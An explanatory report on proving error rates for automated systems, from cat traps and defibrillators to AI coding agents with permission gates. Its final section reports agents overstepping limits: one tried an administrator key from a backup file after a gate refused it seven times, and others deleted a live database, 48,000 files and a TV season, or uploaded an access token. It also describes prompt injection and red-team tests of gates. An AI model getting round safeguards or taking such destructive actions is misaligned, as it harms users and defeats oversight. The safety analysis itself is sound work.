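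For 90% confidence, the 3 becomes 2.3. If a defibrillator correctly classifies all 100 recordings of normal rhythm, we can be 90% confident that its specificity is at least about 97.7%, just above the 97% lower limit that the American Heart Association requires. With one error, that bound would be about 96.2%, and the device would fail.

A trial that finds errors needs more passes to support the same claim. At 95% confidence, the 3 becomes about 4.7 after one error and 7.8 after three, so a limit of 0.5% requires about 950 and 1,550 passes respectively. But a rule that allows no errors rejects many good machines. A trap with a true rate of 0.1%, five times better than the limit, has a 45% chance of making at least one mistake in 600 passes. A trial of 1,550 passes that allows three mistakes protects equally well against a bad trap and accepts the good one 93% of the time.

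### What the field counts prove

The table applies the exact version of this calculation to several cat trap counts, as if every pass were independent.

| Count | Observed rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---:|---:|
| All non-targets, Moseby and colleagues: 0 of 1,024 | 0% | 0.29% |
| Burrowing bettongs in the same trial: 0 of 165 | 0% | 1.8% |
| Spotted-tailed quolls, Rickards and colleagues: 1 of 507 | 0.20% | 0.93% |
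| Eastern quolls in the same trial: 0 of 154 | 0% | 1.9% |
| Common wombats in the same trial: 3 of 25 | 12% | 28% |
| All non-targets, Wayne and colleagues, conservative setting: 1 of 4,296 | 0.02% | 0.11% |

Only the first and last bounds are below 0.5%, and both counts pool many species. The observed rate for spotted-tailed quolls would meet the limit, but the true rate could be nearly twice it. Rickards and colleagues also cite unpublished data from New South Wales with no mistakes in over 4,000 quoll passes, which would lower the bound to less than 0.1%.

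The wombat count is too small to give a precise error rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 28%, but it is enough to show that the trap's rate for wombats exceeds 0.5%. If the true rate were 0.5%, a trial of 25 passes would produce three or more mistakes only about once in 3,800 times. Showing that a machine is bad can therefore take far fewer encounters than the hundreds needed to show that it is good.

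A single mistake in a tiny sample proves much less. The traps in Tasmania selected 1 of 11 hares and rabbits, or 9%. Rickards and colleagues compare this with the manufacturer's national records, in which they say traps selected 0.0004% of 4,895 hares and rabbits. That would be a fiftieth of an animal, so they probably meant a proportion of 0.0004, or two animals.

### When the same animals keep coming back

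All of these bounds are too optimistic if encounters aren't independent. The captive numbats at Perth Zoo made 793 passes, apparently without a mistake, which gives an upper bound of 0.38%. But suppose that ten numbats made all of those passes and that the trap either always or never misreads a given numbat. The trial would then contain only ten independent tests, and the trap could always misread up to 26% of numbats.

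Most cases are between these extremes. If each animal passes m times, and r is the correlation between errors on two passes by the same animal, n passes are worth roughly

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. With 30 animals passing 20 times each and a correlation of 0.2, 600 passes are worth only 125, and the upper bound rises from 0.5% to 2.4%. A trial without errors contains no information about r, so its designers have to assume a value or record many different animals.

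Sites create the same problem. Rickards and colleagues tried to account for differences between sites in their statistical model, but had too few passes by each species at each site for the model to work. They also used wildlife sanctuaries, where they could collect many passes quickly and choose animals of different ages and sizes, but repeated passes by a few captive quolls are weaker evidence than the same number by wild ones.

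### Choosing a threshold from the test data

The rule of three tests a threshold that somebody has already chosen. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to choose one from the data.

The user first sets α, the highest average loss to accept per encounter. For a trap, the loss can be 1 for a wrongful firing and 0 otherwise. The user then collects n labelled passes by non-targets, known as calibration data, and counts how many wrongful firings, k, each threshold would have produced. The method picks the lowest threshold for which

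(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst outcome at the next, unseen encounter. On average, the chance of a wrongful firing at that encounter is then at most α.

If α is 0.5% and there are 999 passes, the method chooses the lowest threshold with at most four wrongful firings. With 199 passes, it allows none. With fewer, even zero wrongful firings isn't enough, so the method chooses the most conservative setting available, which for a trap means never firing.

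The method can work with 199 passes instead of 600 because its guarantee is weaker, holding only on average over the calibration sets the user might have collected. With 199 passes, there is about a 37% chance that the chosen threshold has a true error rate above 0.5%, and a 5% chance that it is above 1.5%. Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, contrast this with a stronger guarantee that holds, with high probability, for the calibration set the user actually has. An agency that calibrates hundreds of traps separately might accept the average guarantee, but a regulator approving one threshold for a whole country needs the stronger one.

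The loss must also never increase as the threshold becomes stricter. Wrongful firings meet this condition, but the share of firings that are wrongful (one minus precision) doesn't, because a stricter threshold may remove more correct firings than wrongful ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their method can fail badly with such a loss. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to such losses under extra assumptions, including that small changes in the data barely change the chosen setting.

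Pooling species remains a problem, so an agency could calibrate separately for each species and use the strictest resulting threshold. For an error rate of 0.5%, the agency would need at least 199 passes by each species, so it couldn't calibrate for many rare ones.

### When the place, season or software changes

The guarantee depends on the calibration passes and the next pass being exchangeable. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues, 2023) defines data as exchangeable if shuffling their order doesn't change their joint probability. In practice, the next pass has to be like a random draw from the same population as the earlier ones. A pass by a new wallaby isn't exchangeable with 20 passes by a different one, and passes in a Tasmanian forest aren't exchangeable with passes in a desert.

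Angelopoulos and colleagues tested their method on images of gut polyps, aiming to miss 10% of the polyp area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the images into calibration and test data, it missed an average of 9.87%. Random splitting makes the two sets alike, but what a trap encounters at a new site differs from its calibration data.

*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) tested a related method at new wildlife-camera sites. The method lists possible species for each photograph, and the list should include the right one 90% of the time. At the new sites it did so only 79.6% of the time, so the error rate was about twice the intended 10%. A correction based on 300 unlabelled photographs from the new sites raised the figure to 88.2%, but the average list grew from 24 species to 46. If a trap fired only when every species on the list was a target, longer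 lists would make it miss more cats.

Wang and Goel found a similar shortfall when they moved between groups of 20 camera locations. Giving old photographs more weight if similar ones were common at the new site restored the promised rate on average. But the weights become unreliable if something common at the new site was rare in the old photographs, such as koalas for a trap that engineers developed in the desert.

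Mathematical bounds for changed conditions often help little in practice. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a bound that sums the differences in conditions between each calibration encounter and the new encounter, where each difference is the largest gap in the probability of any event. With 999 calibration encounters, a gap of 0.1% each adds nearly 100 percentage points to the permitted error rate, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. Farinhas and colleagues use a weighted average of the differences instead of a sum. For independent encounters with equal weights, the same gap would raise a 0.5% limit to at most about 0.7%. Both bounds require the user to know the size of the gap, which is usually unknown.

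Farinhas and colleagues also suggest giving more weight to recent data when conditions drift. In one experiment, they reduced the weight by 1% for each step back in time. Those weights add up to no more than 99, however long the record is, so even a record with no errors could not support an error limit below 1%. Weights that fall fast enough to keep up with seasonal changes may leave too little data for a strict limit.

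A model's accuracy can change with the seasons even if the camera never moves. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, followed 546 wildlife cameras for at least six months each. An off-the-shelf model was over 90% accurate at 161 of them but only 50% to 80% accurate at another 162. At 20 cameras, they retrained the model on all earlier photographs from the site and tested it on the next period. Accuracy fell at every camera, and the average fell from 75.8% to 53.2%. A more careful retraining method raised the average to 82.2% but still made the model less accurate at 5 of the 20, so an update that improves average accuracy can make a particular trap worse.

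A software update also invalidates the old calibration. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) states that when the loss depends on a trained model, that model must stay fixed. Prinster and colleagues offer a partial solution. They limit how much more likely the new version can be to take each action than the old version was, and they use data from the old version, which is known to be safe, to determine how large that limit can be. This works only for actions that the old version sometimes took, and it assumes that the surroundings haven't changed. Their tests included medical question answering and molecule design, but no machine like a trap or a weapon.

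### Why functional-safety standards fit classifiers badly

Engineers who design emergency stops and other protective equipment use functional-safety standards. One of the most general, IEC 61508 from the International Electrotechnical Commission, defines four safety integrity levels, each with a range of permitted failure rates. The standard sets these rates per demand for protective functions needed at most once a year, and per hour for those needed more often.

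| Level | Failures per demand | Dangerous failures per million hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 to 10 |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 0.1 to 1 |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 0.001 to 0.01 |

By the rule of three, even the loosest hourly target would take 300,000 failure-free hours to prove. That is 34 years for one machine, or 125 days for 100 machines. The loosest target at level 4 would take one machine 34,000 years. Engineers therefore calculate hardware failure rates from the failure rates of parts such as relays and sensors. They address design mistakes, including software bugs, by requiring careful specification, review and testing.

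Neither approach fits a learned classifier. When the Felixer misclassifies a pug as a cat, no part has broken, and it may misclassify the same pug every night. Its designers can't write a complete specification of what a cat looks like and check each line of code against it. The number of failures per hour depends on which animals walk past. If non-target animals pass a trap 40 times a night and the false-positive rate is 0.5%, the trap fires wrongly about once every five days, or 8,300 times per million hours. This is over 800 times the loosest hourly target, although the comparison is rough because those targets apply to protective functions, and firing poison is not one.

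ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers both AI inside a safety function and non-AI safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment. It is more useful for the second kind, which the Felixer's pet tag and the counter-drone laser's automatic shut-off resemble. Suppose the Felixer's classifier misreads one dog in 200, and the tag fails to stop the shot one time in 100. If the failures are independent, a tagged dog has a one in 20,000 chance of being shot on each pass. But if only half the dogs wear tags, the average risk is about one in 400, and a more reliable tag would barely reduce it.

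### AI safety standards in 2026

The third edition of IEC 61508, now in draft, will deal with AI more directly. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a notice of the draft from Britain's standards body, BSI, divides AI software into classes. Broadly, existing safety methods are adequate for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no known methods are adequate for Class III. The draft covers Class I on its own and Class II only in combination with a separate specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. For Class III, its safety levels can apply only to the hardware that runs the software. The draft leaves each industry to decide which safety level its risks require.

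The final vote on the general part of IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2026) closed on 13 November 2026, according to a catalogue entry that doesn't give the result. The entry lists new rules on how independent the people checking a system must be, and more detailed rules on their competence. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* predicts publication in early 2027, so engineers were still working to the 2010 edition in early December 2026.

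The companion specification for AI was also unfinished. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, an entry from the German standards body, describes a first part that sets requirements for AI in safety functions and for non-AI functions that guard AI systems. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when voting closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. Carmakers have had their own specification, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), since December 2024.

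From 20 January 2027, the EU's 2023 Machinery Regulation requires an outside body to assess certain machine-learning systems that perform safety functions, if their behaviour evolves wholly or partly by itself. Manufacturers could argue that this requirement excludes a classifier that stops learning before it is sold. The regulation sets no general limit on false positives, so a farm robot's maker would still have to justify its own figure.

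### Who judges the evidence

The systems in the earlier sections had different kinds of judges, each with different information and incentives.

| Judge | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | COTSbot's move to unsupervised injection | can test every version | benefits from a favourable result |
| Independent trial | cat traps in Western Australia | tests real conditions | may cover only one place and version |
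| Product regulator | FDA approval of defibrillators | can refuse or withdraw approval | relies heavily on manufacturers' data |
| Standards body | error limits for each heart rhythm | applies the same published test to everyone | slow to change, and usually can't inspect products |
| Military review | Directive 3000.09 and Patriot's tests | can use secret data | may belong to the organisation that wants the weapon |

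An independent evaluator may still use a different criterion from the regulator's. DBCA, the Western Australian conservation department that ran the cat trap trial with a regional land body, judged the traps safe because they harmed none of the native animals detected. The national limit applies to mistaken identifications whether or not the poison would have harmed the animal, so a land manager needs to know which criterion a trial used.

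It is best for one body to set the limit before the trial, another to collect the data, and the regulator to decide whether to certify the machine. A developer who picks the limit after seeing the results can always choose one that the machine meets. The developer should still help design the trial, because it knows which animals and conditions are likely to confuse the software. Publishing the raw counts by species and site would let outsiders recalculate the bounds, although an army can reasonably keep some data from an enemy.

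### Updates, incidents and withdrawal

Retesting after every software update can take longer than the time until the next update. At the rate seen in the trial by Moseby and colleagues, one trap would need about 16 months to record 600 non-target passes. The manufacturer upgraded the traps in Sturt National Park 11 times in 30 months, or about once every 12 weeks.

Replaying old encounters is much faster. Rickards and colleagues report that the Felixer stores a photograph of each trigger and the distance and timing of every beam the object broke. Engineers could run a new version of the targeting software on thousands of stored passes in an afternoon. If its decisions matched the old version's in every case, much of the old evidence would still apply. Somebody should withhold some of the passes from the developer, because software tuned to a familiar test can do well on it without improving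 in the field. A replay also can't test a new camera that records something the old sensors didn't.

Regulators can agree in advance on the tests an update must pass. When the FDA approves a medical device, it can also approve a plan that sets out what the manufacturer may change later and which tests the new version must pass. If the new version passes, the manufacturer can release it without a new application. The EU's Machinery Regulation requires a new assessment after certain safety-related changes that the manufacturer didn't foresee or plan. The original plan therefore matters, because a vague one could cover almost any update.

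After approval, incident reports can reveal errors that a trial missed, but a report of three dead wallabies gives an error rate only if someone also knows how many wallabies walked past. The Felixer's stored records include both numbers. According to Rickards and colleagues, traps across Australia had selected 1.6% of 8,419 kangaroos and 1.6% of 11,535 wallabies by March 2022. Those rates are over three times the later national limit, and far more precise than a two-week trial could produce. They combine different species, and probably different settings, so the rates at some sites may have been much lower.

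A regulator can also decide in advance how many incidents should trigger withdrawal. Suppose a fleet is allowed an average of one wrongful firing a year. If it is meeting that average and errors are independent, it has only a 2% chance of four or more in a year, so a rule that suspends the fleet after the fourth would rarely suspend one that is within its limit. If the true rate had risen to five a year, the rule would suspend the fleet within a year about 73% of the time. Suspended traps can stay in place and return to photo-only mode, which stops the harm and collects the data needed to find the fault. Restricting missile defence, as the Air Force did with Patriot in 2003, is much riskier.

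### The cost of waiting for proof

Demanding strict proof can delay a system while a worse method stays in use, such as poison baits instead of Felixers, or while patients go without a defibrillator. The delay is worthwhile only if the evidence gathered is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes.

Suppose baits kill 20 non-target animals a year in a reserve. A new trap would probably kill two, but there is a one in five chance that it would kill 50. The expected number is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6, so switching immediately is better than another year of baits. But if a two-month trial could show which number is right, the agency could use baits during the trial and then choose the safer method, which would reduce the expected deaths over the year to 8. With these figures, a trial is better than switching immediately only if it takes less than five months.

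This calculation assumes that nobody would notice a bad trap in use. If the trap photographs every shot and somebody checks the pictures weekly, switching immediately becomes less risky. The calculation also assumes that the agency knows how many animals the baits kill. People often have better data on a new machine than on the practice it would replace, and baits leave no record of what eats them. A regulator that requires 600 clean passes from the machine should at least ask for an estimate of the harm from the alternative.

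The agency could also increase the number of armed traps as evidence accumulates. After n clean passes, the upper bound on the error rate is about 3/n, so the next n passes should produce no more than about three wrongful firings on average. If those are clean too, the evidence has doubled, and the next stage can be twice as large. Ten doublings would take the agency from 600 passes to over 600,000. After a major software change or a move to a different habitat, the agency would have to start again with fewer armed traps.

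This approach suits traps, where each error does limited harm and animals pass every night, much better than missile defence, where years may go by without a real attack and one error can kill an aircrew. Patriot crews can practise on recorded tracks and simulated attacks, and friendly aircraft can fly past batteries that are unable to fire. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the 30 days of the Iraq war, so a battery that only recorded what it would have shot at could have gathered evidence quickly, but it would not have stopped any missiles.

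## AI agents that can take irreversible actions

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it act, for example by running commands, changing files or sending messages. A Felixer's only irreversible action is to fire, whereas an agent with access to a company's servers could delete a database, publish a password or cancel a colleague's work. Nobody can list all of the agent's possible mistakes in advance.

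### How an agent differs from a trap

The Felixer's makers decided what counts as a target before they sold it. With an agent, the right action depends on what the user wants, which the user may not have made clear. In an example that Anthropic adapted from its internal incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work in a programming project). The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server, though the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The agent could have known everything about the branches and still not known which ones the user meant.

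The effect of a command also depends on where the agent runs it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a routine command that clears out old build files. In one project, it deletes only files that the computer can regenerate, but in another, the project's settings make it delete the source code and its history.

Outsiders may also try to mislead an agent by planting instructions in a web page or file that it will read, which is called prompt injection. An attacker can keep rewording the instructions until one version works, so an error rate measured in ordinary use is a poor guide to how often the agent will fail under attack.

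An agent may also look for another route when something blocks it. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a test of coding agents, describes a run in which a permission gate refused the same destructive request seven times. The agent reported afterwards that it had tried several credentials, including an administrator's key from a backup file. With no gate and only neutral instructions, agents crossed a boundary in just 4 of 60 runs, though the true rate could be from about 2% to 16%.

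### Deleted databases and files

PocketOS makes software for car rental businesses. Its founder said a programming agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and its backups with a single request to its hosting provider, Railway. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the outage lasted 30 hours.

Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives Railway's side. Nobody had told the agent to delete anything. It was trying to fix an unrelated problem and found an access key on the user's machine. The key worked across the customer's whole account, although Railway also offers keys limited to one project. Railway's website already delayed such deletions by 48 hours, but deletions requested directly by software took effect at once. Railway later recovered all the data, and Abdelwahab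 says the backups had only looked unavailable. The deletion was therefore reversible, but the customer had no way of knowing that at the time.

Other cases are less well documented. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Claude Code destroyed a developer's work. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the likely cause in its title. A junction is a link that makes one folder appear inside another, so a program that follows it while deleting can remove files from a folder nobody meant to touch. In Sweden, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished television season weeks before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish TV show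 before premiere* adds that the broadcaster postponed the premiere.

Anthropic's log includes an agent that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster and another that tried to alter a live database. None of these cases involved an attacker, as far as the accounts show. We can't calculate an error rate from them because nobody has counted the similar sessions that ended safely.

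### How Claude Code's gate works

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic has sorted actions roughly by how easily someone can undo them. The agent can read and search files without going through the permission gate's classifier, since reading and searching change nothing. It can also edit most files in the project folder without this check, since programmers normally keep earlier versions. The classifier checks most other actions, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the machine.

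The classifier is a separate language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations, so they can't influence whether the classifier approves a deletion. Anthropic also withholds the contents of files and web pages the agent has read, so instructions planted there can't reach the classifier directly.

Each check begins with a fast filter that answers only yes or no and is instructed to block if in doubt. If the filter passes the action, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier looks at the same information again, reasons in writing and makes the final decision. The table gives Anthropic's results.

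| Test set | Error | Fast filter alone | With reasoning stage |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| 10,000 real actions from employees' sessions | harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | dangerous action let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 invented attempts to leak data | dangerous action let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An overeager action is one where the agent tries to help but goes further than the user would approve. The reasoning stage can release actions the filter has flagged but can't block any the filter has passed, so it was bound to reduce needless blocks and could only increase the number of dangerous actions let through. The size of that increase is less certain. The 17% let through after both stages is 9 of the 52 cases, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 30%. The 6.6% let through by the filter alone doesn't correspond to a whole number of cases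 (three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%), so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Either way, adding the reasoning stage let through only about five or six more dangerous actions.

The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because it contains only those that an employee refused or someone flagged later. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it, so better knowledge of what commands do would not have prevented those errors.

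*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), an independent stress test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found far higher miss rates than Anthropic had reported.

Anthropic measured the 17% on an older version of the gate. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default. The safety company Apollo Research also attacked the gate with invented cases, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The miss rate on those cases fell from 12% to 7%, and part of that improvement was on attacks Anthropic had never seen.

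### What a needless block costs

The reasoning stage may be too lenient, since a needless block usually requires only a retry. If one checked action in 1,000 is dangerous, then in 100,000 actions the reasoning stage prevents about 8,100 needless blocks but lets through about 10 more of the 100 dangerous actions. That is worthwhile only if a dangerous action does less harm, on average, than about 780 needless blocks. If each needless block wastes ten seconds, 780 of them waste a little over two hours. Losing a scratch file does less harm than that delay, but losing a customer database does more.

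Needless blocks do more harm when they are frequent, though. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the gate pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. With the fast filter alone, harmless actions would trigger 20 blocks after about 235 checks, compared with about 5,000 with the reasoning stage. Users would then spend much more time approving commands by hand, and in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, people caught far fewer dangerous commands than the gate did. The reasoning stage is therefore easier to justify for routine commands than for irreversible ones.

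The fallback of asking a person works only when someone is there to answer. Anthropic originally ended an unattended run after repeated blocks. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent now keeps working, though the blocked action still doesn't run. This prevents repeated blocks on a harmless command from ending an overnight job, but it also removes a point at which someone would have had to find out why the gate kept blocking the agent.

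### Prohibitions and manual review

By default, the gate stops the agent from mass-deleting cloud storage, changing live systems or irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, but a user can override these blocks by naming the exact action. A request to "clean up the repo", for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. The built-in rule against leaking data is stricter, according to Anthropic's configuration guide. No request can override it while auto mode is on, so a user who wants to send the data has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The stricter rule makes sense because a leaked secret can't be recalled, whereas a deleted database may have a backup.

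These prohibitions work only if the classifier correctly identifies the type of action. Organisations can add fixed rules that block particular commands before they reach the classifier. These rules don't depend on a model's judgement, but somebody has to think of each one in advance.

Claude Code has a separate check for commands that would delete a whole disk or the user's home folder. By default, when the check detects such a command during a terminal session in auto mode, Claude Code prompts the user for approval and blocks the command if nobody responds within two minutes. Patriot's automatic mode, by contrast, fired unless a person intervened.

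*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article, describes customers who follow the company's advice to review high-stakes changes themselves. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, turns auto mode off when working on live infrastructure and verifies each action by hand. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, ban commands that delete a folder and everything in it. About 10% of one Gusto team's sessions included a block, but Vorwerck doesn't report how many of those blocks were correct.

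### Whether the gate reduces harm in real use

Serious unrequested harm was more common in flagged sessions with manual approval (6.3%) than in those under the gate (2.4%). Anthropic drew these sessions from May and June 2026, and only from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. The comparison is limited because users chose their own mode and because it covers only flagged sessions.

Suppose 10 sessions in every 1,000 did serious harm in both modes, and the safety systems flagged all of them. If those systems also flagged 149 harmless manual sessions per 1,000 and 407 harmless gated ones, the share of flagged sessions that were harmful would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in gated mode, even though the gate had not reduced serious harm. Gated sessions might attract more harmless flags if, for example, the systems flagged attempts that the gate had already blocked. The bias could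 also run the other way and make the gate look less effective than it is. Comparing the number of harmful sessions per 1,000 sessions in each mode would be fairer, and randomly assigning the mode would be better still.

### How OpenAI's rules compare

OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area enforced by the operating system. By default, the agent can change files only in its workspace and has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Actions inside the sandbox need no approval. In Auto-review mode, a second AI agent reviews requests to act outside the sandbox.

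*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. Only 720 needed to leave the sandbox, and an automated reviewer approved 713 of them. After the seven refusals, the agent found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times. The user was therefore interrupted three times instead of 720. These counts don't show whether any of the 713 approved actions were dangerous.

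The reviewer failed to refuse 9.7% of invented cases of overeagerness. Anthropic's miss rate was higher, at 17%, but Anthropic used real cases, and either company's set may have been harder.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes blocking actions similar to those on Anthropic's list, including leaks of private data and destructive actions that risk irreversible damage. Both companies allow some risky actions when the user clearly requests them. OpenAI stops the agent after repeated refusals, whereas Claude Code now lets an unattended run continue. OpenAI also still asks the user before Codex may operate another application on the computer. Both companies' rules specify which actions need a check, but not the highest acceptable rate of wrongful actions.

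Anthropic commissioned a comparison from another company, Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 42 (5.8%) succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results, so they may be out of date.

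If all 720 attempts were independent, zero successes would put the upper bound on the success rate at about 0.4%. But if the ten attempts at each scenario always ended the same way, there were effectively only 72 independent attempts, and the bound is about 4%. The test also can't show how much Anthropic's gate contributed, because only 0.09% of the attacks on the Claude models succeeded without it. OpenAI's restrictions had a clearer effect, since 19% of the attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded without them.

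### An error budget for a fleet of agents

A company that runs many agents could set an error budget by multiplying the rates at each stage. The table gives an example for a fleet that takes a million actions a day.

| Quantity | Rate | Number a day | Basis |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Irreversible actions | 0.8% | 8,000 | Anthropic's estimate |
| Of those, actions the user would not want | 1 in 1,000 | 8 | assumption |
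| Of those, actions the gate lets through | 17% | 1.4 | Anthropic's 52 cases |
| Of those, actions that do serious harm | 10% | 0.14 | assumption |

The 0.8% comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which used Claude to classify 998,481 actions by customers' agents. The paper counted sending an email to a customer as irreversible, so most irreversible actions probably do little harm even when they are wrong.

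With these figures, the fleet would do serious harm about 50 times a year, or anywhere from about 23 to 88 times given the uncertainty in the 17% alone. The total depends even more on the assumption that one irreversible action in 1,000 is unwanted. If the true rate were one in 10,000, the total would be about five a year, and if it were one in 100, about 500. The company should therefore measure that rate on its own agents before spending much on improving the gate.

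If the company allows at most 12 serious cases a year, the gate's miss rate would have to fall to about 4%. To show that it had, the company would need to test the gate on at least 75 dangerous cases with no misses. Or it could keep the same gate and use backups or delays to make three quarters of the serious cases recoverable.

The gate would also block about 4,000 harmless actions a day and only about seven unwanted irreversible ones. It would stop some reversible mistakes too, but a user who looked into the blocks would find that most were needless and might be tempted to turn the gate off. The calculation leaves out any errors that people catch. Anthropic estimated that 73% of the actions in its sample had a person involved in some way, but that person may not have checked the action.

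### Agents and physical equipment

Most of the evidence on agents' errors comes from programming, but Anthropic's sample included one group of actions for moving sodium metal and other reactive chemicals around a laboratory. Claude rated these actions at 4.8 out of 10 for risk, among the highest scores in Anthropic's published examples. It rated them at 2.9 for autonomy, which suggests that the agents were mostly following explicit instructions. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the actions involved real chemicals or a simulation. The sample suggests that developers are exploring this kind of work, but it can't show how often an agent would make a mistake, such as picking up the wrong container.

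Derner's robot gate, described earlier, executed none of 142 unsafe instructions. By the rule of three, its true error rate could still be about 2%. The test used written instructions, so it measured whether the system would decide to act, not whether a robot arm would then drop or spill something. The Bumblebee interceptor drone can recognise targets automatically, but this is a narrower task than interpreting an open-ended request.

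Agents can also affect machines indirectly, by writing their software. At Nuro, Vorwerck reports, agents work overnight on the self-driving system's performance metrics and propose code changes that engineers can review in the morning. For example, an agent may study cases the system failed to detect. Reducing those failures could increase false alarms and make a car brake for no reason, so the tests have to measure both kinds of error. But the agent isn't driving, and engineers have time to reject a bad change before it reaches a car.

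### Which earlier methods carry over

The photo-only trial used for traps partly carries over to AI agents. A company can run a gate silently, recording what it would have blocked while people approve actions as usual. This measures needless blocks well, because harmless actions are plentiful, but it is much less informative about dangerous actions, which are rare and varied. The results may also go out of date sooner, because an agent may get a new tool or a completely different task tomorrow, whereas the species around a forest trap will probably be the same next month.

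Testing each action on a copy avoids some of this problem. Wu and colleagues built a gate called Caper that saves the state of the agent's workspace, runs the proposed command there with no network access, and gives a reviewing model a report of what changed. Caper keeps the changes if the reviewer approves them and otherwise restores the saved state. In a benchmark of 682 programming tasks, 6.7% ended in harm with Caper, compared with 14.8% to 21.2% with six other systems and 19.7% with no approval.

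The researchers also built 102 dangerous tasks, each with a harmless twin that used the same request and command. The reviewing model blocked 63 of the harmless twins when it had only the session text, and one when it had Caper's report. Having a model predict the command's effects reduced harm, but 63 harmless twins were still blocked. Observing the effects was therefore a much better way to tell dangerous tasks from harmless ones. The researchers designed both Caper and these tasks, so an outside test would be useful.

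Caper goes further than a Felixer in photo-only mode because it tries out the actual command and can keep the result. This added a delay of only about half a second per approved command. But Caper can't rehearse an email to a real customer or a change on someone else's server, and the command might behave differently another time. In a laboratory, an agent could rehearse its movements in simulation or with water, but that wouldn't show how the real chemicals react.

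Setting error limits by class of action also makes sense for agents. Defibrillator software has different accuracy goals for different heart rhythms, and a gate could have different limits for deleting data, leaking secrets and spending money. Anthropic already has different rules for different classes, but the 17% miss rate pools all 52 overeager actions. If those actions were split evenly among five classes, each class would have about ten, and a class with no observed misses could still have a true miss rate as high as 26%. Developers would need many more examples of dangerous actions before they could certify a separate limit for each class.

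Caps on damage need more adaptation. A Felixer with ten cartridges can shoot at most ten animals, but limiting an agent to ten commands would offer little protection, because one command can delete everything the agent can access. The cap therefore has to be on access, as it is with OpenAI's sandbox and Railway's narrower keys. If the PocketOS agent had needed only a test system, a key restricted to that system would have kept it away from the live database. Laboratories can use physical caps, such as a pump that holds only a small volume or a heater that can't exceed a safe temperature, which work whatever instructions the agent sends.

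Deletion is the agent action best suited to a reversible first step. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletions requested by software. The delay helps only if it applies to every way of deleting data, which it previously did not. Someone also has to notice the deletion within those 48 hours. If an agent deletes a database at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the company has until 6 p.m. on Sunday to restore it, and nobody may be at work during that time. The agent also shouldn't have permission to shorten the delay.

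Delays are less useful against leaks. A company can hold an outgoing message for a few minutes, but can't recover a secret once an outsider has read it. One system that Wu and colleagues tested showed the agent its changes after each command and relied on it to undo any mistakes. Under that system, 21.2% of the 682 tasks ended in harm, which was no better than having no approval. The researchers attribute this to credentials that the agent had already sent out.

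A laboratory agent could measure chemicals into separate containers and wait for a chemist to check them before mixing them. This first step is reversible because the chemist can still set aside a wrong chemical, which is impossible once the chemicals have reacted.
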